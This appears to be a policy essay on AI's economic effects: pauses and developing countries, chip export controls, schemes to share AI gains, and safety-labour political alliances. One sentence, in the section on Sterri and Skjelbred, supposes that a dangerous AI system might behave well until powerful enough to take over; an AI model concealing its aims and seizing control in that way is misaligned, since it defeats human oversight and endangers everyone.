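A frontier pause would not save the call-centre jobs if existing models can already do them. It might do more for countries that hope to industrialise. Amodei notes that several East Asian economies grew by about 10 per cent a year in the late twentieth century with policies that favoured exports, and that automation could make development harder for countries that have not yet industrialised. A country growing that fast would become about a tenth richer with each extra year before machines could undercut its factory workers. But few poor countries are growing that fast, and the others would gain less from the extra time.

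Lokshin (2026), in *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, modelled trade in computing power for 85 countries and found that countries with cheap electricity could rarely replace lost exports by selling it. Chips cost about the same everywhere and make up most of the expense, so production costs differ by only 12 to 20 per cent between countries. If chips and other equipment account for $85 of every $100 spent, halving the price of electricity saves at most $7.50. A lender who charges slightly more because he distrusts the government can cancel that saving. Lokshin concludes that stable rules, credible contracts and buyers' trust matter more than cheap power.

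People in poorer countries also have less control over the risk of an AI catastrophe. An American who thinks AI companies are taking too much risk can vote for a candidate who would restrain them, but a Kenyan cannot. If someone misused an AI model to engineer an epidemic, countries with few hospital beds would probably suffer most. Bostrom's argument that people with fewer years left should accept more risk is weak in poorer countries unless those people can expect to receive the treatments that AI helps develop.

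### What governments asked for in New Delhi

In February 2026, New Delhi hosted the AI Impact Summit, the fourth in a series that began at Bletchley Park in Britain and the first in the Global South (Nolan, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). The summit's declaration (AI Impact Summit, 2026) calls mainly for access, including affordable connectivity and AI resources, so that all countries can "develop, adopt and deploy AI". It also supports open-source applications, shared research infrastructure and training for workers.

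The specific measures are voluntary and include a charter on the "democratic diffusion" of AI, a collection of successful uses for other countries to copy, and guiding principles for retraining. The declaration does not commit anyone to pay for computing power or to compensate countries that lose exports. It recognises the importance of security, but does not mention catastrophic risk and contains no request to slow down.

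Eighty-seven countries, the European Union and a UN agricultural fund endorsed the text. The countries included Kenya, Ethiopia, Bangladesh, Indonesia, Brazil and Mexico, but also the United States, China and Russia. Because the text had to be acceptable to all of them, it is weak evidence of what the poorer countries would have asked for on their own. It also came seven months before Amodei called for a slowdown, so it cannot be a response to him.

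Still, almost everything in it concerns diffusion, and a government could consistently want both cheaper access to existing AI and slower development of frontier AI. Faster diffusion has its own dangers. According to the Irish Examiner's *Rapid spread of AI may worsen global inequality, UN warns* (2026), a UN panel warned in the summer that the rapid spread of AI could worsen global inequality, and it proposed a shared framework for responsible development.

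### China's objection

In September, China dismissed the calls for pacing as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that confrontation and "malicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. Amodei had written that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the United States and the world. Open Magazine's *AI’s Brake War* (2026) describes China as promoting cooperation while rejecting the idea that AI governance is a contest others must stop China from winning.

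Guo criticizes the confrontation more than the slowdown. But Amodei would combine pacing with limits on China's access to chips, which also gives China reason to suspect that pacing would protect an American lead. Fist and colleagues estimate that lead at about eight months. If companies in both countries slowed to half speed, Chinese companies would need 16 months instead of eight to reach the current American level. If only American companies slowed to half speed, Chinese companies would catch up with them in 16 months, which is the outcome President Trump fears. For both governments to accept a slowdown, it would therefore have to address the American lead as well as the speed of development.

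### Chip export controls

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China and some other countries since 2022. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, explains the security argument that large amounts of computing power could help China build AI for military planning, intelligence analysis and autonomous weapons. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, add that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power and that democracies have little time to pull ahead. Safety advocates such as Amodei also support the restrictions because a larger lead would let American companies slow down without falling behind.

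The controls have limited China's access without ending it. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, about a third of China's computing power, although the true number could be between 290,000 and 1.6 million. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, traced likely routes through university purchases and Southeast Asian ports. Epoch AI also estimates that Huawei, China's main chip designer, will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. China's government also restricts supply. Crawford cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia chips were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

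A chip that could run a military planning system could also read scans in a provincial hospital, so export controls withhold civilian benefits along with military ones. The controls can also affect countries other than China. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, a gap Epoch AI considers consistent with smuggling. Stricter checks on that route could delay deliveries to honest buyers in Southeast Asia. And if Chinese companies have fewer chips, they can serve fewer customers abroad, which leaves an African health ministry with fewer suppliers to choose from and less chance of a low price.

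## How could the gains be shared, and does sharing have to come first?

The US government can tax most of the leading AI companies and many of the businesses that save money by using AI. It therefore has more ways to share the gains than a poor country that only loses exports. The main proposals differ in who pays, how soon people benefit and whether they slow automation.

| Instrument | Who pays | When people benefit | Does it slow AI? |
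|---|---|---|---|
| Wage insurance | Government | After they take a lower-paid job | No |
| Job-retention credits | Government, through lower taxes on employers | While they keep their jobs | Slows job losses, not AI research |
| Token tax | AI companies, and customers if prices rise | When government spends the revenue | Slightly, for the uses it covers |
| Basic income | Taxpayers | From the first payment | Only through the taxes that fund it |
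| Capital accounts | Government, or companies that donate shares | Mostly after years of growth | No |
| Public fund that owns AI shares | Shareholders or taxpayers | When the fund pays dividends | Could slow it or speed it up |
| Windfall clause | Shareholders of an extremely profitable AI company | Only if profits become enormous | Hardly |

### Help for people who lose their jobs

Wage insurance pays people who lose a job and then accept a lower-paid one. Suppose a clerk who earned $60,000 finds new work at $45,000. In the version Amodei describes in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, she would receive the missing $15,000. She would get nothing until she found a job, which would give her a reason to take one soon.

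Anthropic (2026) proposes capped, temporary wage insurance in its *Economic Policy Framework*. It cites American evidence that such insurance can pay for itself, because people who return to work sooner claim less in unemployment benefits and pay more tax. Studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging.

A job-retention credit lowers the taxes of a company that adopts AI but moves its staff into different work instead of dismissing them. Some of the money inevitably goes to companies for workers they would have kept anyway. Suppose a company receives $10,000 for each of 60 workers and would have dismissed only ten of them without the credit. The government spends $600,000 to save ten jobs, or $60,000 per job. Anthropic supports such credits but warns that they can keep unproductive firms in business and attract fraud.

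OpenAI has suggested similar incentives, modelled on tax breaks for research, according to PQ Magazine's *Time to modernise the tax base*. Some free-market economists want to help workers by removing a bias in the tax code. In Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025), Revana Sharfuddin of the Mercatus Center points out that American companies can deduct the full cost of an AI system immediately but face limits on deducting the cost of training workers. She would let them deduct all job-related training immediately too.

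Anthropic's framework ties its policies to the unemployment rate:

- At about 5 per cent, government would offer wage insurance, retention credits and training grants, and open investment accounts for citizens.
- At about 10 per cent, it would extend unemployment insurance and make monthly payments to people who have used up their benefits or cannot find a first job.
- Above any level in past recessions, it might need new taxes to fund a basic income or a public fund. Anthropic says it is not yet ready to recommend specific policies for this case.

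If unemployment reached 10 per cent, Anthropic would also support rules and incentives that slow worker displacement, provided they applied to every firm. Brookings calls such rules "brakes" and distinguishes them from "steers", such as retention credits, which influence employers' choices. These brakes would not slow frontier development.

The unemployment rate could greatly understate the damage because it leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. Suppose 95 of 100 workers have jobs and five are looking for one. If eight lose their jobs and don't look for new ones, the labour force shrinks to 92, five of whom are unemployed, so the official rate rises only from 5 to 5.4 per cent. Anthropic wants governments to watch wages and labour force participation as well, but does not say what level of either should trigger more help.

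### Taxes on AI output

AI companies charge many customers by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a percentage tax on those sales. At 10 per cent, a company would owe 10 cents on a $1 bill and might raise its price to recover some of the tax. The cloud provider that runs the model would check the number of tokens and report the tax due.

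The country where the customer lives would collect the tax, wherever the model runs. Kenya could tax Kenyans' use of an American chatbot, for example, so poorer countries would get some revenue even without AI companies of their own.

Irwin and colleagues would charge the token tax only to final consumers, because taxing business use could discourage investment and raise costs at every stage of production. But exempting businesses removes much of the tax's protection for workers. An insurer that replaced its claims department with AI agents would pay no token tax on them, while a student would pay it when she asked a chatbot about her homework. The proposal therefore does little to correct the bias Irwin and colleagues criticize, that governments tax human work more heavily than machines. They also haven't settled how to tax people who run open-weight models on their own computers, since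 those people don't buy tokens.

The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood think token taxes suit an economy where humans still do most of the consuming. If AI systems came to use most resources, Korinek and Lockwood would consider taxing computing hardware instead, although this would discourage investment. Anthropic has said that such taxes deserve serious study even though they would reduce its revenue.

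OpenAI's proposals would apply to the insurer. The company wants governments to rely less on payroll taxes and more on taxes on profits and capital gains, and it raises the possibility of taxing automated labour, according to City AM's *OpenAI calls for 'tax on automated labour'*. Like a robot tax, a tax on automated labour would mainly change close decisions about whether to automate. A tax on profits would affect those decisions much less, but it would collect more from the companies that gained most.

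### The cost of a basic income

Paying $12,000 a year to each of about 260 million American adults would cost $3.1 trillion. Raising that much with a 20 per cent tax would require taxing $15.6 trillion of income, about half of what the whole US economy produces in a year (a little over $30 trillion).

A 20 per cent tax on wages alone would not fund the $12,000 payments. American workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024, according to Prospect, so the tax would raise about $2.4 trillion. A government could fund the payments today by also taxing profits, rents and other income, but this would redistribute existing income. Someone with $60,000 of taxable income would pay $12,000 in tax and get $12,000 back, while anyone with more would lose money.

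Many supporters hope to avoid this conflict by taxing new income from AI. The table shows how much each adult would receive from a 20 per cent tax on that new income alone, assuming that output starts at $30 trillion and all the extra output is taxable.

| Growth in output due to AI | Extra output per year | Yearly payment per adult |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55% | $165 billion | $127 |
| 10% | $3 trillion | $2,300 |
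| 52% | $15.6 trillion | $12,000 |
| 100% | $30 trillion | $23,000 |

The top row uses Acemoglu's estimate for a whole decade. Paying the full $12,000 would require an economy about 50 per cent larger than today's, which would take 21 years at 2 per cent growth and less than four and a half at 10 per cent. Even then, a clerk who lost a $60,000 job and found no other work would be $48,000 worse off. A basic income of this size could prevent destitution but not replace most people's wages.

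### Giving people shares

Owning investments could give people a growing income without a new vote on every payment. The US government has begun to open investment accounts for children at birth. Anthropic wants to extend them to young adults and workers whose jobs AI threatens, and eventually to everyone of working age. The accounts can hold only index funds, as Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes, but Anthropic would also let them receive shares in AI companies. Owners could withdraw money to retrain or move house.

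Such accounts help little at first. If the government put $5,000 into the clerk's account and the money grew by 7 per cent a year, she would have about $7,000 after five years, or six weeks of her old pay, and about $19,300 after 20 years. Anthropic accepts that the accounts would not cushion people who lose their jobs soon, and gives the slow growth as a reason to open them before any disruption is visible.

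A public fund could own company shares on everyone's behalf. In "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age" (April 2026), OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI companies and in firms that adopt AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. The paper does not specify where the money would come from. Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, adds that Altman has elsewhere suggested an annual tax of 2.5 per cent of large companies' market value, paid in shares. If the fund kept all its shares, it would own more than a fifth of each company after ten years and half after about 28.

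OpenAI has also discussed donating 1 to 5 per cent of its own shares, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*. The Fulcrum estimates that 5 per cent stakes in OpenAI and other large companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, would be worth about $800 billion.

Senator Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced in June 2026, would make AI companies transfer 50 per cent of their shares at once to a fund run by a seven-member commission. The government would also gain votes and seats on company boards, according to a Congressional Research Service study described in IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026). The study warns that companies or shareholders could challenge the compulsory transfer as unconstitutional.

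Blueprint for Free Speech's *How public good can trump private profit* values four leading developers at about $7.7 trillion and says the bill would pay citizens 5 per cent a year. A half stake in the four companies would therefore yield about $193 billion a year, or $740 per adult. At the same rate, the $800 billion fund would yield $154 per adult. A fund would need about $62 trillion of shares to pay every adult $12,000 a year. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) says the bill would also direct money to housing and other public needs. That would leave less for dividends if both came from the same returns.

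A fund of AI shares could act as a kind of insurance for workers, because it would do well if AI companies made large profits by replacing them. But cheap open-weight models might hold down AI companies' profits even as their customers dismissed staff, who would then get only a small dividend. Futurism also objects that a fund would tie people's welfare to the technology industry's booms and busts. A fund that owned shares across the whole economy, as OpenAI suggests, would reduce both risks.

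### Public ownership and safety

A government that owns half of an AI company may become less willing to restrain it. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) warns that public ownership would encourage officials to remove regulations, suppress competition and promote AI even where it is unsuitable. In *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, Kimball (2026) objects to the plan on market grounds, arguing that the government would have great control over the companies and a reason never to let them fail.

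Board seats could also let the government order more safety testing. But any delay that lowered profits would lower voters' dividends, so a safety advocate has good reason to prefer a fund with a small stake in many industries, or a tax that does not depend on share prices. Fortune (2026) points out that ownership would not necessarily make AI companies pay for the disruption they cause, because policymakers would still have to agree on how to use any income.

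People on different sides support some form of shared ownership. An article from the Hoover Institution, a think tank, raises doubts about Sanders's plan but cites polls in which most American workers support an AI investment fund or dividend. The polls don't show whether those workers prefer OpenAI's gift or Sanders's transfer, which differ tenfold in the size of the stake.

### Pledges to share a windfall

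In 2020, researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed a windfall clause, a binding promise by an AI company to give away part of its profits if they became extraordinarily large. Companies would sign before anyone knew which of them would earn such profits, when the promise would cost each of them little.

Suppose the clause took a fifth of any yearly profits a company made above 1 per cent of world output. If world output were $100 trillion, a company with $2 trillion in profits would pay $200 billion, or about $25 for every person on Earth. A company with $900 billion in profits would pay nothing, even if it had put millions of people out of work. The clause would therefore help if one company captured a large part of the world economy, but not in a more ordinary boom. It could, however, send money to countries that have no power to tax that company.

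Neither Anthropic's framework nor OpenAI's announcements contain such a commitment. Anthropic says it is "ready and willing to pay our fair share" and that AI companies with transformative returns must ensure those returns are shared broadly. Siddarth and Zaremba's *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* commits an initial $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation to research, pilots and support for workers, and lists windfall mechanisms among ideas worth studying. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announces grants to 14 projects, including the Windfall Trust's working groups on economic policy and a study of AI taxes by the Tax Foundation. The projects will report in 2027.

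### Growth first or sharing first?

People who would let the economy grow before redistributing much can argue that nobody yet knows how much there will be to share or how many people will need help. Fortune (2026) reported that Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic, reviewed 18 months of the company's research in July 2026 and saw no significant effect of AI on American employment. If that continued, a large programme for displaced workers would have few people to help, and heavy taxes might delay useful services.

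Amodei also expects fast growth to create the tax base for sharing, but that is only partly true under present tax rules. Suppose a government takes 30 per cent of workers' income and 15 per cent of owners' income. If output rises from 100 units to 150 while the labour share falls from 60 per cent to 35, revenue rises from 24 units to about 30. As a share of output, however, revenue falls from 24 per cent to about 20, just as more people need support. A government that relied on growth would still have to raise taxes on capital.

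Governments can act quickly in a crisis. When the pandemic closed American workplaces in March 2020, Congress approved direct payments within weeks. Delivering aid through existing systems was harder, and according to Anthropic, many states took months to extend unemployment benefits. These delays are an argument for repairing the payment systems now, even if the payments themselves can wait.

Those who want sharing to come first fear that workers will lose the power to demand it. An employer who needs workers must listen when they threaten to strike, and a government that relies on income tax needs them to earn wages. Irwin and colleagues argue that a state funded by AI would have less reason to look after its citizens, as is the case in some oil states. They want governments to enact token taxes before that incentive weakens.

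Their example of oil states is weaker than they suggest. They write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, but Saudi Arabia is a rich country that supports many of its citizens with public jobs and subsidies. Its citizens do lack a say in government. Norway also earns a great deal from oil but remains a democracy with generous public services, which contradicts the idea that such revenue must ruin a state. It had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil, which supports acting early.

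People can also win transfers without working. Most American pensioners don't work, yet politicians hesitate to cut their benefits because they vote. Workers who lose their jobs to AI would keep their votes too. But votes protect them only as long as rulers obey election results, and rulers with automated police and officials would find it easier not to. The argument about lost bargaining power is therefore much stronger if AI replaces nearly everyone, including those who enforce the law, than if it replaces a fifth of office workers.

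Irwin and colleagues note that wages in industrial Britain stagnated from about 1790 to 1830, well beyond the weaving trade. This history gives some support to each side. Workers eventually shared in the growth, as people who favour growth first might expect, but someone who started work at 20 in 1790 was 60 by 1830. The factories also still needed workers, who could later organise and bargain, so the history doesn't show that people would win a share from an economy that did not need them.

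Political support for sharing the gains may come too late. According to Axios' *OpenAI proposes new AI doom scenario* (2026), many of OpenAI's ideas would become politically viable only after severe disruption. If workers lose bargaining power during that disruption, the best opportunity to pass a law could be brief. A legislature could instead pass the law early and have payments start automatically when wages or employment fall. Siddarth and Zaremba suggest tax rates and dividends that respond to such indicators.

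### Would promises made now hold?

A government that promises future payments by law can later repeal that law. Alaska, whose oil fund Siddarth and Zaremba cite as a model, has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. The state constitution protects the fund's principal but not the dividend. In 2016, after oil revenue had fallen, the governor vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, and the state's supreme court later upheld the veto. The fund remains and residents still receive a dividend, so the state has partly kept its promise.

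Companies can also change their promises. When OpenAI first took outside investors in 2019, it capped their returns at 100 times their investment and promised the rest to its nonprofit. In its 2025 restructuring, it dropped the cap and instead gave the nonprofit about a quarter of the company. The nonprofit may get more from this arrangement than from the original one if OpenAI does fairly well. But it would get far less if OpenAI captured a large part of the world economy, which is the outcome the cap was meant for.

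Shares that citizens already own are harder to take away. The constitutional protection of property that could block Sanders's transfer would also protect people's accounts from a later government. A windfall clause would be safer if companies put shares in an independent trust now instead of promising to pay from future profits. Ownership still depends on powerful people obeying the courts, so it cannot fully address the fear that AI will let a few people rule without anyone's consent. But it would give most people some protection in the many futures where the law still works.

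### Changing the economic system

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues think that sharing the proceeds of growth doesn't address the main problem. They argue that companies competing for profit and speed will neglect safety, and that explosive growth would badly damage the environment. They draw on post-growth economics, whose supporters want rich countries to pursue well-being within environmental limits rather than a larger economy.

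Under their proposals, governments would cap resource use, treat AI as a commons and favour AI tools over systems that act on their own. Governments would also introduce a wealth tax and a basic income if AI caused mass unemployment. Unlike most of the other sharing schemes, these proposals are meant to slow AI.

The obvious objection is that growth pays for the transfers. In a $30 trillion economy that does not grow, a $12,000 basic income would take about 10 per cent of output from people who now receive it. If output grew by 52 per cent, the same payment would take about 7 per cent, and the people who paid for it could still be much richer. A wealth tax would also raise less if governments ended growth, because investors pay high prices for AI shares in the hope that profits will rise.

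A rich country could still afford the payment without growth. France's social spending is already about 30 per cent of its output. But every gain for one person would then be a loss for another, and the people with the most to lose have the most influence. O'Neill and colleagues would have to win that political fight before AI weakened workers further.

Their argument about competition is stronger than their claim that a growth economy would train AI to pursue exponential growth. Developers train models to complete tasks, and a model does not acquire a country's economic goals just because a company there built it. Profit pushes companies to hurry, but governments also want powerful AI for their armies, and a country that gave up economic growth could still fear a rival's weapons.

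## How do arguments about safety and jobs combine in politics?

People who fear an AI catastrophe and people who fear for their jobs can support the same restriction for different reasons. Halting data centre construction, for example, would leave AI companies with less computing power to train more capable models and to automate office work.

On 15 September 2026, three days after Amodei called for a slowdown, Senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon appeared at a conference in Washington about the dangers of AI. Sanders is the best-known socialist in the Senate. Bannon, formerly Donald Trump's chief strategist, is a leading right-wing populist. As Barrett (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground*, they agreed that unchecked AI is dangerous and that the federal government is too slow to restrain it.

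### Sanders and Bannon

Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon both worry about AI's safety as well as its effect on jobs. Sanders's Senate staff estimated in October 2025 that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years, and he has also warned that people could lose control of superintelligent AI. Bannon told Axios in 2025 that AI would eviscerate entry-level office jobs for people under 30, and later that year he signed the Future of Life Institute's call to prohibit superintelligence.

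Sanders and Bannon both want to curb AI, but they agree much less about how. *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (Javaid and Huo, 2026) describes their policy proposals as far apart. Sanders wants a public fund to own half of each AI company. A right-wing populist who distrusts Washington as much as Silicon Valley could want to stop the same companies without wanting the government to own them.

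Some on the left reject the alliance. Liz Shuler, who leads the largest American union federation, and Randi Weingarten, who leads a large teachers' union, also took part in the conference. The World Socialist Web Site attacked them and Sanders in *The “Pro-Human Assembly” on AI* (2026) for allying with the "fascist right".

Such a broad alliance can block a law more easily than it can write one. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a provision that would have kept states from enforcing most AI laws for up to ten years. Safety advocates, unions, children's groups and Bannon's allies had all opposed the provision, and they could do so without agreeing on which laws the states should pass.

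### Where the aims conflict

A worker whose employer is replacing staff with current models wants to slow the use of those models. A safety advocate may be happy for the employer to keep using them, as long as nobody trains a much more capable one. The table compares how several restrictions would serve each aim.

| Restriction | Risk of catastrophe | Jobs that existing AI threatens |
|---|---|---|
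| Pause in training more capable models | Falls if researchers use the time well | Little change for years at firms that use only part of what models can do |
| Moving computing power from research to customers | Falls | May disappear sooner |
| Tax on replacing workers with AI | Little change, since research continues | Disappear more slowly |
| Safety tests before release | Falls if the tests work | Little change once a model passes |
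| Halt to new data centres | Uncertain, since companies may protect their research | Disappear more slowly as computing power runs short |

An AI company could use the differences between unions and safety advocates to split their alliance. It could offer to pay for retraining and give a year's notice of job cuts if Congress dropped mandatory safety tests. A union might reasonably accept, since the tests would save few of its members' jobs. The company could also accept the tests if Congress dropped a tax on automation, and some safety advocates would take that deal.

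AI populists and safety advocates also disagree about what would count as success. In *The AI Factions*, a guide to the groups that shape AI politics, Gage (2026) writes that AI populists object to who controls AI, not to the technology itself. If the public took control of the leading companies, much of the populists' objection would disappear, but a safety advocate who thinks nobody knows how to control superintelligence would be just as worried.

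### A plan to turn unrest into a ban

In *Automation and Its Discontents*, a paper in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, the philosophers Sterri and Skjelbred ask how safety advocates could win a lasting ban on advanced AI research, and propose deliberately using workers' anger. They are responding to Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, who argued that preventing small AI accidents might leave the public complacent. Those three suggested allowing accidents to happen and using them to win support for a ban.

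Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that it is right to let people come to serious harm for such an uncertain goal, or that it would work. Companies could describe an accident that killed a few people as a technical fault they can fix, while a near-extinction might come too late. A dangerous system might also behave well until it was powerful enough to take over, so there might be no warning.

They would rely on automation instead. Their argument has six main premises:

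1. Humanity may need a ban on advanced AI research to survive, or at least a moratorium while safety researchers catch up.
2. Governments will not impose a ban and keep enforcing it until many people can see that AI harms them.
3. AI will replace workers quickly, or workers will come to expect it to.
4. Workers who suffer one sudden shock will unite against AI, even across borders. If the change is gradual, governments can calm them with small concessions, and many will blame themselves for not learning new skills.
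5. Labour movements can turn this anger into a demand for a ban on research.
6. The shock will come before AI can destroy humanity, because investors will stop paying for better models unless companies make money from the existing ones.

An unpleasant consequence of the fourth premise is that safety advocates might temporarily have to support faster automation and oppose job protections, taxes on AI use and a basic income, because those protections would soften the shock. Sterri and Skjelbred write that "workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion."

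They admit that this is ethically dubious, but consider it better than allowing accidents. They point out that society already lets firms replace workers with machines, largely because automation makes almost everyone richer in the long run. That defence does not fit their own plan very well, because the plan is meant to ban the more advanced AI that would produce much of the long-run gain. Workers would suffer the losses, while everyone gave up part of the benefit meant to justify them.

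Sterri and Skjelbred also acknowledge that mass unemployment could make a catastrophe more likely. More people with technical skills might be willing to commit atrocities, authoritarian parties might gain support, and tension between countries might rise.

### Would such a coalition last?

Compensating workers could break up the coalition behind a ban. Suppose 35 per cent of voters support a ban because they fear catastrophe and another 25 per cent because they fear for their jobs, for a total of 60 per cent. If wage insurance or a basic income satisfies half of the second group, support falls to 47.5 per cent, although the risk of catastrophe has not changed. Sterri and Skjelbred concede this when they advise opposing such payments. A ban might have to last for decades, and a government that wanted to end it would only have to compensate displaced workers fairly.

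The coalition could also win rules that restrict the use of AI but not research. Workers lose their jobs when employers use AI, so the natural demand is a ban on that use. Sterri and Skjelbred warn that a ban on deployment would probably leave research running. Investors could fund more powerful models while lobbying against the ban, and a sudden release after it ended would be more dangerous than a gradual one. They use this to argue against slowing automation in advance, but it is just as much a problem for their own plan, because they give little reason to expect angry workers to demand a ban on research instead.

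A ban on research would also come too late for many of its supporters. Once unemployment had risen enough to start a mass movement, existing models would already be doing the jobs people had lost, and halting work on more advanced models would not bring those jobs back. Sterri and Skjelbred note that workers might even demand an end to safety research, fearing that it would lead to more advanced systems, but hope that labour movements would learn to distinguish safety research from capabilities research.

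The sixth premise is weaker now that AI companies use their most capable models internally before release. A company can fund that work with income from older models, so its best models can become much more capable than the ones most employers use. The need to satisfy investors limits how long a company can do this, but it does not guarantee that mass unemployment will come first.

In the United States, companies have so far mostly hired fewer office workers instead of dismissing them. According to the fourth premise, such gradual change should divide workers, but voters turned against data centres anyway. This suggests that people can organise against AI without first losing their jobs. However, the laws they voted for restrict buildings, and a company can still do dangerous research in the ones it already has.

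Sterri and Skjelbred imagine one group of safety advocates speeding up automation while another befriends the unions, and they concede that the plan could also fail if it became public. A union that learned its allies had opposed help for the unemployed would have good reason to leave. Anthropic, the best-funded company on the safety side, has instead proposed wage insurance and retraining grants.

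### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Many AI ethics researchers distrust safety advocates for an older reason. They say talk of extinction draws attention away from the harms AI already causes, including job losses. *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Some critics even suggest that companies talk about extinction to distract people from those present harms.

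The charge assumes that the total amount of attention is fixed. Suppose newspapers print 100 articles a year about the dangers of AI, 20 of them about extinction. If the number about extinction rises to 50 and the total stays the same, the number about other harms falls from 80 to 50. But if the alarm makes editors more interested in AI generally and the total rises to 150, the number about other harms rises to 100. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, points out that either could happen, so only evidence can show which does.

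Häggström, who works mostly on safety, describes two early tests but regards neither result as conclusive. Grunewald tracked measures of attention and resources for AI ethics after two open letters about extreme risks in spring 2023. Attention and resources both grew substantially during the rest of that year, although the success of ChatGPT could have caused much of the increase. In an experiment by Friedrich, people who had first read about AI safety were more willing to support work on the problems that concern AI ethics.

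The largest test is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), in which two political scientists at the University of Zurich ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate harms, and the third about benefits. A control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ only in topic.

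Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second and third experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. The table shows how reading about existential risks changed the ratings. An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses.

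| Rating | Study 1 (scale 1–5) | Study 2 (scale 1–10) | Study 3 (scale 1–5) | Study 3 (scale 1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | +0.28* | – | +0.25* | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | +0.18* | – | +0.12 | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | – | +0.36 | – | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | – | −0.42 | – | +0.11 |

If talk of extinction distracted people, the figures in the last three rows should be negative. Only one is negative, a fall of 0.42 points in the second study. It narrowly missed significance after the correction for testing many hypotheses, and it did not reappear in the larger third study. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and about three of those would pass an ordinary 5 per cent test by luck alone.

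People in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. Job losses were among their greatest concerns. Politicians who warn about extinction therefore probably do not make voters care less about unemployment, at least not right away.

But the experiments measured opinions just after a few minutes of reading, and years of news coverage might have other effects. More importantly, participants could rate both dangers as serious without having to choose between them, while legislators and funders have limited time and money. A Senate committee that spends its only free afternoon on engineered viruses cannot also spend it on warehouse wages, and a foundation cannot give the same money to two fields. Alarm about extinction could therefore still draw their attention away from jobs. A direct test would compare hearings, bills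 and grants on both subjects before and after a surge of such alarm.

### What voters told pollsters

The 2026 polls found widespread hostility to AI but provide less evidence of the reasons for it. In NBC's exit poll in November, 56 per cent of voters said that "AI and data centers" were a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Gage. Because that wording combines two subjects, the 56 per cent could include voters angry about their electricity bills, voters who fear extinction, and voters who want more data centres built.

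In May, Gallup found that seven in ten Americans opposed building AI data centres in their local area. People can object to the noise of a nearby data centre and still be glad to use the chatbot it runs. The Future of Life Institute's poll covered a different issue, superintelligence. Each poll suggests that a majority supports some restriction, but the results don't show that the same people make up both majorities, or that they would still support a restriction that left them worse off.

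### Campaign money and the midterms

Campaign groups on both sides spent heavily before the November 2026 congressional elections, mostly through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited amounts as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. By Gage's count, groups on the industry's side spent $27.9 million and groups that favour restrictions spent $44.4 million. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites another tracker's total of $79 million across 68 seats.

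| Groups | Main backers | Aim | Result in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Light regulation and one federal law that overrides state laws | Lost the three competitive races it chose; won mostly in safe seats |
| Public First | Anthropic and some of its staff | Binding safety rules for frontier companies | Its Democrats won; its Republicans mostly lost |
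| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | AI workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | Make the AI industry's money a liability for candidates | Every candidate they opposed lost |

Safety and labour interests combine in Guardrails Alliance, which takes money from both AI employees and teachers' unions. Anthropic gave $40 million to a nonprofit linked to Public First but did not allow it to spend that money on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Amodei gave $1 million of his own money.

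The largest fight was over a Democratic congressional primary in New York. One candidate was Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law. Sledge calculates that the two main networks spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing him, out of $50.7 million in all the primaries. Leading the Future opposed Bores, and he lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

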